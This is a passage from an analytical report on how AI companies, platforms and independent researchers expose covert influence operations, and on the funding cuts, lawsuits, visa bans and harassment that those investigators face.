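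Company reports can also give outsiders a place to start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a covert influence operation called "No Bell", which Code for Africa, a network of journalism and civic technology groups, then investigated further. A regional group can do work that is difficult for a company in San Francisco, such as interviewing local editors or recognising a false biography. But a follow-up starts from the names the company chose to publish, so it is more likely to extend the company's findings than to discover what the company missed.

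### OpenAI's October 2026 cases

Fact-checkers had already come across one of the operations OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026, without knowing who was behind it. In March, Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit people to fight for Ukraine. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls the operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center.

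The operators also made fake recordings. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that one seemed to capture Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, which came out in May during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

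Outsiders could show that each of these stories was false, but OpenAI could connect them because the operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports and discuss wages, hiring and dismissals. OpenAI concluded from this that the Russian group probably controlled the center rather than just watching it. Huo says the material reveals more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

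The center's staff in Latin America apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), they produced most of its research themselves, in good faith. A search for AI-written text would therefore have missed most of what the center published. The staff are also the best source for checking OpenAI's account, since they may still have contracts, messages and records of who paid them.

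OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a particular Russian organisation. It reported that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a reported successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. The operators may have worked for Politology, but people also ask about competitors and possible clients, so OpenAI was right to be cautious.

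The other operation, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen online publications between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI did not identify the publications. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, names one of the invented writers, Ervin B. Hoskins, whose articles appeared in a small Florida newspaper, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. Anyone can search for more articles under that name, and the editors can search their email for the original pitches.

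OpenAI did not name the publications, possibly to spare the editors embarrassment, which makes its ratings difficult to check. It put Bogus Bylines in Category Four, which requires amplification by mainstream media, and whether that is right depends on what the publications are. OpenAI described them as small to medium-sized, though one had nearly two million Facebook followers, and the articles often drew few comments.

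Dark Clark's Category Five rating is easier to examine because some of the reactions were public. Johnson links the high ratings to fact-checks and official denials. Category Five is for stories that prominent people amplify. A denial shows that a rumour reached the authorities, but a minister who calls a recording fake is not repeating its claim the way Elon Musk repeated the fake USAID video. OpenAI may have had other evidence for the rating, but the denials alone arguably do not justify it.

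### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

X gave outsiders much less to work with. On 27 August 2026 it announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said about 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy policy. Nitzberg (2026) reported both numbers in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X published some screenshots but named no accounts.

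Darren Linvill of Clemson found a way to check part of the claim. According to Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, he noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in X's screenshots. A search for it in Clemson's system, which keeps data from suspended X accounts, returned 90 posts, all from January. Many linked to news stories, including local reports on an electricity auction, and others had AI-generated cartoons of data centre owners getting rich while families opened their bills.

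Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, and none had any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X therefore appears to have suspended these accounts seven months before it told the public about them. Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said that no real people had seen the posts.

The evidence supports most of that conclusion. Fifty-nine accounts are about 30% of the 200, and those using other hashtags might have done better. Posts with zero engagement may also still have been read. But accounts that X suspended after two or three posts are very unlikely to have had much influence on a national debate.

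Nobody outside X could check the other accounts, which numbered about 199,800. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, points out that X did not say what these accounts were doing. They might have been promoting Chinese foreign policy, selling cryptocurrency or doing nothing. X also gave no evidence that the accounts were Chinese.

Some independent evidence makes the claim about data centres more plausible. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had included an AI-edited image of a data centre that a probably inauthentic account had posted on X. This suggests that fake accounts were already posting about data centres, but that account may have had nothing to do with X's bot farm.

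The announcement was useful to people who wanted more data centres. *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda* (Bolt, 2026) has a headline that seems to say the whole farm was pushing this propaganda, when only 0.1% of its accounts were. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) gave the correct numbers, but its headline went well beyond them, and its own summary said polls showed that opposition was already widespread. Republicans in Congress had been asking about foreign campaigns against data centres since at least June, when a House committee requested briefings from the FBI and the White House.

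Walker notes that X also had an interest in the subject, because Elon Musk's AI businesses depend on data centres. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it does not mean that X invented the accounts, and Linvill's search suggests that at least some of them were real. X could have published a table of a few pages giving each of the 200 accounts' suspension date, number of posts and number of views. Journalists would then have seen, before they wrote their headlines, that the campaign had failed.

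Twitter used to make its disclosures easier to check. In 2019 it disclosed 936 core accounts from a Chinese operation against the Hong Kong protests, along with a larger network of about 200,000 spam accounts. In 2020 it disclosed another Chinese operation, with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that amplified them. Outsiders could not check the counts of spam and amplifier accounts then either, but they could read the core accounts' posts in Twitter's archives.

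Linvill's check worked because X's screenshots happened to show a rare hashtag and Clemson happened to have saved the posts. If X had cropped out the hashtag, its claim might have gone unchallenged.

### Campaigns that no AI company can see

OpenAI could expose Dark Clark because the people running it described their work to ChatGPT. If they had used an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no reports about wages or dismissals. Lupa Media would still have found the false video, but the connection to Russia might have remained unknown.

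AI companies' reports therefore describe only operators who used a company's service and whom the company caught. Each exposure gives careful operators a reason to leave commercial services. If they do, these reports could list fewer operations even as the use of AI rises. Operators who stay can also divide the work among several services, as those behind Stop News apparently did.

AI agents make this gap more serious. If an agent using an open-weight model writes and posts the content, the planning stays on the operator's machines. In September 2026, The New York Times investigated campaigns run by AI agents on open-weight models. IntelEye, a company named in connection with them, issued a denial.

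A dispute of that kind is hard to settle without evidence of the instructions given to the model. If the model is hosted, its developer could search its records for the customer's instructions and might say publicly whether it found any. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, so an investigator would need a leak, a former employee or a server that the operator had failed to secure.

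If operators switch to open-weight models, other companies may still hold useful records. An operator who rents computing power leaves payment details with a cloud provider, though the provider may not look at what customers run. Platforms would still have their login and device records, and Meta's detection does not depend on knowing which model wrote a text. The switch would therefore hurt AI companies' investigations much more than Meta's. It would also make outside investigators more dependent on the platforms, since they could no longer expect an AI company to publish the operators' plans.

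### Estimating what everyone missed

Companies and outside investigators can estimate how many operations they have missed by comparing their lists of known operations to see how much they overlap. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

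The numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose that a company has found 40 operations in a year and outside investigators have found 30, with ten on both lists. The company found ten of the outsiders' 30, or one third. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all operations, the company probably found about a third of the total as well. The estimate is:

40 × 30 / 10 = 120

Together, the two lists contain 60 different operations (40 + 30 − 10), so both groups would have missed about 60 more.

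This assumes that the groups worked independently, which they often don't. Suppose that five of the ten shared operations were on the outsiders' list only because the company had published threat indicators for them. Without those five, the outsiders would have found 25 operations, with five in common, and the estimate would be:

40 × 25 / 5 = 200

Shared tips made the investigators look more thorough than they were. The Burke Institute would cause the same problem in a comparison of Meta's and OpenAI's lists, since it is on Meta's list only because of information from OpenAI. Correcting for such tips requires knowing how each group found each operation, which Meta omits from five of nine case studies.

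Estimates can also be too low when nobody shares anything, because some operations are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 operations, 50 clumsy and 150 careful, and two groups each independently find 60% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones. Each group would list 45 operations. About 20 would be on both lists, nearly all of them clumsy, and the method would give an estimated total of only a little over 100. That estimate would miss almost half the operations, mostly the careful ones that investigators should worry about most.

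Specialisation has the opposite effect. If a company looks only at Facebook while outsiders look mostly at X and Telegram, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. Meta's August report includes a network run by a Ukrainian in Bulgaria that promoted support for Ukraine's military. Groups that search mainly for Russian operations would probably miss it, however skilled they were.

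Small mistakes in matching can also change the estimate. Someone who compared two lists by name alone could count Operation Overload twice, because it has three names. In the first example, missing two of the ten matches would raise the estimate from 120 to 150. Meta describes the original Doppelganger campaign and three smaller ones by the same actors, and researchers might count these as one operation or four.

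With a third list, researchers could check whether two of the lists overlap more than expected and adjust the estimate. The groups compiling the lists would first have to agree on what counts as one operation, cover the same platforms and dates, and record where each lead came from. Until they do, a small overlap between company and outside lists is a reason to suspect that many operations remain undiscovered, but researchers cannot reliably use it to estimate how many.

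## Keeping investigators funded, safe and accountable

Comparing lists of operations takes staff time that few outside groups can spare. In 2025, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR), an association of people who study technology platforms, gathered surveys, interviews and case studies from nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries. Of respondents, 85% called a lack of resources their biggest challenge, according to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*. The true share may be lower, because CITR campaigns on these researchers' behalf and people with problems may be more likely to respond.

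### What an investigation costs

Investigators rarely publish the cost of a single investigation, so this rough budget uses assumed figures for everything except the price of X's data. Suppose two people spend three months on one network. If each costs $70,000 a year to employ, their pay comes to $35,000. Three months of X's Pro tier adds $15,000, and translation, storage and a lawyer's review might add $5,000. The total is $55,000, so a group with $500,000 a year could afford nine such investigations if it did nothing else. If the investigators were unpaid volunteers, each investigation would still cost $20,000.

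Fact-checkers, who do related work, have better data on their budgets than investigators of influence operations do. Vera Files' *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* describes a survey of 137 fact-checking organisations covering 2025. Nearly three quarters had budgets under $500,000, and 57% got at least half their income from one funder, according to PressOne.PH's *State of the fact-checkers*. The share that cut staff rose from 15% in 2024 to 38% in 2025. Investigators may be in a similar position, since many rely on the same governments and foundations.

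### What each funder does to independence

Government grants can pay for years of work, but they also make a group vulnerable to politics. At EU DisinfoLab's annual conference in Vilnius in October 2026, for example, one panel discussed whether the United States had become a source of foreign information manipulation in Europe, and another discussed how researchers were coping with pressure from the US government. *Two Targets, One Tactic as US Sanctions ICC and Silences #DisInfo2026* (Sulzer, 2026) cites a Politico report that the State Department had told its embassies to express displeasure about both panels, verbally and not in writing.

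Two days before the conference opened, Canada and Lithuania asked the organisers to remove their ministries' logos, and the EEAS did the same a day later, according to Daily Baltic's *Expert says Lithuania’s concessions to Washington are not democratic norm* (2026). That left France as the only main sponsor. The EEAS told Jahangir and Fleck that the framing of some discussions did not match the EU's official positions (*Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics*, 2026).

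The panel on the United States went ahead, and EEAS and Canadian officials still took part in the conference, so the sponsors did not control the programme. It was unclear whether they had withdrawn any money. But the organisers now know that discussing the United States can drive sponsors away. EU DisinfoLab has told its newsletter readers that, without more support, it may eventually have to raise the conference's fees.

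Foundations have less reason to protect a government's foreign policy, but they influence findings by choosing what to fund. *Funders keep missing disinformation's real battleground* (Angelo, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Corpus Ong and Dean Jackson, who spent two years holding workshops and interviews with more than 100 civil society leaders. Angelo, a journalist in the Philippines, concludes from it that the field has been asking the wrong questions and funding the wrong answers. A funder interested mainly in Russia will tend to get reports about Russia, which may partly explain why investigators know so little about campaigns in languages such as Thai.

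Platforms can support investigators with money or data, and can stop at any time. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its paid fact-checking programme in the United States. On 26 October 2022 Twitter gave researchers archives of data on six networks that had targeted that year's US midterm elections. Elon Musk bought the company the next day, and it later stopped sharing these archives. A group that depends on a platform's money also has a reason to go easy on it, and readers can't tell whether it has.

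No single small donor can dictate findings, but a dramatic discovery probably raises more money than a report that an operation failed. Unpaid volunteers answer to no funder, but they may have strong political views, and they have the least protection if somebody sues them.

### How American support shrank

The Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), a university programme that studied online abuse, published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform removals between 2019 and 2024. Its former research manager, Renée DiResta, gives that count in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026). A House of Representatives subcommittee subpoenaed SIO in 2023 on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling on visas, the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts that SIO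 lost its funding and leadership under pressure from that inquiry and private lawsuits, and wound down. When the wind-down was reported in June 2024, Stanford denied that it was dismantling SIO because of outside pressure and said the programme's founding grants were running out.

Federal offices closed next. The State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC), which countered foreign propaganda, lost its authority on 23 December 2024 when Congress did not renew it. In a letter that July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) had called the center's role important but warned that its work risked restricting free speech. EUISS's *Parting ways?* (2025) reports that the department closed a smaller successor office in April 2025, after the government had cut similar teams at the FBI and at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Director of National Intelligence then announced plans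 to close the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

Cancelled grants did the most damage outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Cuts Starve Internet Watchdogs That Fight Disinformation* (2025) reported that a Kosovo start-up hunting Russian disinformation had closed a weekly show. One grant recipient told GIJN that the US government had ended signed contracts after work had started, and that some Russian and Iranian exile media lost their whole annual budget in a day. Transitions' *Infowar threat to upcoming European elections* quotes an assessment that the funding freeze was especially disruptive in countries such as Hungary and Bulgaria, where local philanthropy is weak. Both countries held elections in April 2026.

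Free Press Unlimited, a Dutch organisation that supports independent media, estimates that cuts to US freedom-of-expression programmes total at least $1.7 billion. Of the 57 partner media groups it surveyed in 2026, 37% had lost between 26% and 50% of their budgets and another 26% had lost more than half. Most of the money cut had never gone to investigators of influence operations. The figures show how badly the cuts affected the local newsrooms that investigators work with, but not how many investigations stopped.

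The US government still has some interest in the subject. On 26 August 2026 a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to map bot networks and investigate coordinated campaigns, working partly with academics and civil society.

### What Europe has offered

European funders have not filled the gap. The recipient who spoke to GIJN described a "snowball effect" in 2025, as European governments moved money to defence. The EU funds some useful work, including EDMO BELUX 2.0, a fact-checking and research project for Belgium and Luxembourg, but EU grants run for fixed terms. One of the larger projects, veraAI, ran from September 2022 to 14 November 2025 to build verification tools for journalists and researchers, according to EU DisinfoLab's project list (2026).

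Most new funding is small or has only been promised. EU DisinfoLab's newsletter mentions a €2 million OECD-EEA initiative that covers six countries, or about €330,000 each if they share it equally. In its November 2025 Democracy Shield plan, the European Commission promised support for civil society and independent fact-checking. In July 2025 it had also proposed €8.6 billion for AgoraEU, a programme that would run from 2028 to 2034, but that sum covers culture and media as well as civil society, and investigators would have to compete for a small part of it.

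DFRLab (2026) warned in April that the next EU budget might fail to meet member states' own goals for democratic resilience. EU DisinfoLab's *From expertise to action against disinformation* describes "quasi-permanent financial precarity" among the groups whose research supports EU enforcement. Both organisations would benefit from a bigger budget, but their complaint about short grants is convincing, because an investigator who leaves when a project ends takes away years of knowledge about one network.

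Investigators who move from American to European grants would still face political risk. Several pro-European think tanks, including the Jacques Delors Institute, lost EU operating grants after Eurosceptic groups accused EU-funded organisations of spreading "EU propaganda", according to BCSDN's *The defunding of EU civil society and think tanks*.

### Lawsuits and visa bans

Legal costs can exhaust an investigator's funds even if they win every case. Stanford spent a seven-figure sum responding to investigations and lawsuits over its election work, according to *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026). That is at least twice the annual budget of most of the fact-checking organisations in the 2025 survey. Scraping has also led to lawsuits. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists in which half had received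 at least one legal threat because of their work.

The US government has also used immigration law. On 28 May 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions for foreigners responsible for censoring Americans. The examples in an internal memorandum were mostly actions by officials, such as fining platforms or threatening arrests. In December an internal cable went much further. It told consular officers to search the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation or combating disinformation. If officers found any, they were to look for grounds to refuse the visa.

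On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the EU fined X, Rubio barred five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act.
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued unsuccessfully.
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for "disinformation risk".
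- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German non-profit that helps targets of online abuse.

Rubio said the five had led efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed. Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident, and two days later a New York court temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. None of the five is known mainly for tracing covert networks, but the cable's wording would include people who do that work.

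CITR sued in March 2026. It told the court that some foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and that it had suspended its in-person events in the United States. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by penalising research and advocacy for their viewpoint.

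The ruling gives researchers limited protection. Boasberg did not decide whether any individual visa refusal or deportation was lawful, and the government can still act on other grounds. He also rejected CITR's request for a broad order against retaliation, because he saw no concrete threat beyond the policy itself. The Knight Institute, which helped bring the case, lists CITR as still waiting for a ruling on its request to clarify the order on its page *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

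An appeals court could also take a different view. In a D.C. Circuit (2026) sanctions case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in June that the First Amendment does not cover what foreigners say abroad. That was one judge's opinion about a foreigner's own speech, whereas CITR's argument also relies on its American members' right to hear from and work with foreign colleagues.

### Harassment, impersonation and exhaustion

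Nearly 70% of the researchers in the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's 2025 report said they had faced threats to their safety because of their work. The coalition (2026) lists smear campaigns, coordinated harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address). It can be hard to tell criticism from intimidation. Before the Vilnius conference, several participants received emails from Michael Shellenberger, a newsletter writer who has accused disinformation researchers of censorship. Adam Fivenson, one of the speakers, said the emails seemed like a warning, according to Daily Baltic's *US pressure drove Lithuania, Canada and EU to drop conference support* (2026). But this is only Fivenson's account, and writers also email people they intend to criticise as part of ordinary reporting.

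Operators also exploit investigators' reputations by attributing false findings to them. In October 2023 a fake BBC video claimed that Bellingcat had found Ukrainian weapons in the hands of Hamas, and Eliot Higgins had to deny publicly that Bellingcat had reported this. A group can limit the damage by keeping a complete public list of its reports, so that anyone can check whether a finding attributed to it is real.

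The work is also tiring. CITR notes that AI has increased the amount of violent and disturbing material that researchers have to look at. They can mute videos, view them in black and white, and take turns with the worst ones. Taking turns is difficult for a team as small as Antibot4Navalny.

### What anonymity protects

Anonymity makes it harder for an operator to find a volunteer's home or employer, and harder for a company to sue. It matters most to people with relatives in countries such as Russia or Iran, where the authorities could punish the family.

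Anonymity protects investigators, but it also takes away the usual ways readers judge a source. They cannot check who funds an anonymous group, what its members believe or whether they have made serious mistakes under other names. An intelligence service could even invent a group of "volunteers" to expose a rival's operations. The same problem affects the field's critics. DataRepublican, a pseudonymous account known for mapping government grants, accused many organisations of belonging to a "Deep State". DiResta reports that the account's owner, Jennica Pounds, was also working for the US Defense Department and had not told her followers.

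A long-held pseudonym is better than no name at all, because readers can judge its record. *Under Pressure* has two authors, one of whom writes as "Dissent Doe". An established newsroom or university can also learn an investigator's identity in confidence, check for conflicts of interest and repeat the analysis. Antibot4Navalny's claims about Matryoshka became much easier to believe after AFP and VIGINUM examined the accounts themselves.

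### The case that investigators helped to censor

Critics argue that a government that may not suppress lawful speech should not pay or prompt private groups to suppress it. Their best evidence concerns organisations that rated news sites. After a 14-month investigation, the Republican-led House Committee on Small Business (2024) concluded that the GEC had evaded its international mandate by funding and promoting companies whose tools could be used against domestic speech. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reports that NewsGuard and two other companies shared a $25,000 contract from the State Department and the Pentagon, and that GEC-funded companies ran a test involving American media in the winter of 2020–21. The Global Disinformation Index had listed The Blaze among the ten "riskiest" US news sites, all of which leaned conservative or libertarian.

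An advertiser who trusts such a list may stop buying space on a lawful website, and the website's owners get no chance to respond. This is a serious objection even if the government's contribution was small. NewsGuard also reported a high failure rate in its audit of chatbots and Russian propaganda, so doubts about its judgement affect that evidence too.

Two conservative outlets and the state of Texas sued the State Department over the GEC. The court refused to dismiss the case. When the Justice Department announced a settlement in April 2026, the Trump administration was in charge of the defence and agreed with the plaintiffs. The Justice Department said the previous administration had "muted speech it didn't like", but no judge ruled on whether that was true.

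The accusation that researchers helped the government censor Americans centres on the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which SIO ran with three other research organisations during the 2020 election. The EIP tracked rumours about voting, took tips from election officials, civil society groups and the GEC, and reported some posts to platforms. On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, an under secretary at the State Department, published what she called the "GEC Files" in a thread on X. She described the EIP as a "government censorship-by-proxy operation" that had let the GEC target domestic speech.

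DiResta, the main respondent, helped lead the EIP and was among those whom Congress subpoenaed and private plaintiffs sued, so she is defending her own work. But her reply relies mostly on the EIP's tracking records, which others can check because a House subcommittee published them in 2023.

The EIP handled 639 relevant cases, and the GEC submitted 15 tips. Thirteen of those named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as Russia's RT. The EIP raised nine with technology companies, and DiResta says none of the 15 asked anyone to remove anything. Platforms took no visible action on 65% of all the links the EIP reported. They labelled 21%, removed 13% and partly blocked 1%. Rogers also cited 475,581 tweets connected with one tip, but that number came from a later study of how far the story had spread, not from a count of reported or removed posts.

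That tip, about leaked videos of left-wing activists and federal employees discussing the election, is still the critics' best example. The GEC analyst wrote that possible links to "U.S. persons" prevented further investigation, and passed the material to the EIP because foreign outlets might amplify it. Three days later the same analyst reported that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was amplifying it. DiResta adds that State Department lawyers in the first Trump administration had approved the GEC's participation.

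These records are strong evidence that there was no scheme to censor millions of posts, but they do not fully answer a narrower objection. An official who sends Americans' political posts to a group that reports posts to platforms makes action against those posts more likely, even without asking for their removal. DiResta says removals were concentrated in clear violations such as phishing and fake official accounts, but platforms also labelled about one link in five, and some of those posts were presumably lawful opinions.

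The courts have not settled that objection. DiResta reports that an appeals court found "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship. She also reports that in summer 2026 a judge dismissed *Hines v. Stamos*, a case against the EIP's researchers, after years of evidence-gathering failed to show that the EIP caused the removal of the plaintiffs' posts. That lack of proof does not decide what officials should be allowed to pass on.

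Critics also see political bias, because the EIP expected foreign interference but ended up studying mainly claims by Donald Trump and his allies. DiResta replies that most of the rumours came from them that year, and that the EIP had invited both parties to send tips. Finding more false claims on one side does not prove bias if that side spread more of them. A fairer test would be whether the EIP treated similar posts from both sides the same way. In its work on foreign operations, SIO did also study a covert pro-American network linked to Pentagon contractors.

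The charge of exaggeration fits some investigators better than others. When SIO and DFRLab studied the six networks that Twitter disclosed in October 2022, they found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets (84%) had received no likes, and they reported that the networks had largely failed. Groups that have to raise money every year are under more pressure to make a threat sound large, and they can do so with accurate figures by headlining the number of emails or views.

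Investigators can avoid much of this dispute by reporting deception instead of opinions. A platform or a critic can test the claim that "these 40 accounts use stolen photographs and one operator runs them", while "this website is a disinformation risk" depends far more on the speaker's judgement. A group can also refuse government tips about domestic speech and regularly publish a count of what it reported to platforms and what they did about it. The EIP published such a count in March 2021, long before the subpoenas.

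### Who checks the investigators?

No regulator licenses people to investigate influence operations, and giving a government that power would be risky. Investigators can follow voluntary standards instead. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office wrote with the University of California, Berkeley, explains how to collect, preserve and verify online material so that it can be used as evidence in court. The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires members to be non-partisan, disclose their funding, explain their methods and correct mistakes openly, and outside assessors check whether they comply. Most of these requirements also apply to attributing covert networks, although neither standard was written specifically for that purpose.

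The table estimates which practices a group without paid staff could manage.

| Practice | What it requires | Can volunteers afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating methods, thresholds and confidence | A few hours of writing | Yes |
| Archiving evidence with hashes | Free software and some storage | Yes |
| Dated corrections, posted wherever the mistake appeared | Willingness to admit mistakes | Yes |
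| Review by someone who tries to disprove the finding | A few days of an experienced person's time | Yes, if groups review each other's work |
| Sharing account lists with other researchers | Secure storage and rules on who gets access | Usually only with a university or non-profit |
| Academic peer review | Months of waiting and revision | Rarely, and too slow for an election |
| Legal review and insurance | Thousands of dollars | No, unless a larger organisation pays |
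| An outside audit | Complete records and an auditor's fee | No |

Corrections take the fewest resources of these measures and probably do the most to build trust. In a useful correction, investigators state what was wrong, how the error happened and which conclusions change. Quietly editing the original page does more harm than good, because journalists who copied the mistake are unlikely to find out.

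People whom an investigator wrongly labels as fake need a way to object as well as a correction. If a group gives a platform a list of 1,000 accounts and 98% are fake, the other 20 belong to real people, who may lose their accounts without knowing why. The group should publish an address for objections, have someone other than the original analyst review each one, and answer within days. If it was wrong, it should tell the platform and everyone else who received the list. It should not demand a passport as proof, since a real person may have good reasons to use a pseudonym. Volunteers can manage this for a list of 50 accounts but would struggle with 5,000, which is a good reason for them to publish shorter lists.

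Good records also carry a risk. Outsiders could check Rogers's claims only because the EIP had logged its cases, but Congress obtained those logs by subpoena and critics used them to accuse the people who kept them. Investigators need to keep their evidence, their reasoning and every report they make to a platform, but they should store sources' names and volunteers' home addresses separately, or delete them once nobody needs them. The group has to set a rule for deletion in advance and follow it, because destroying records after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.
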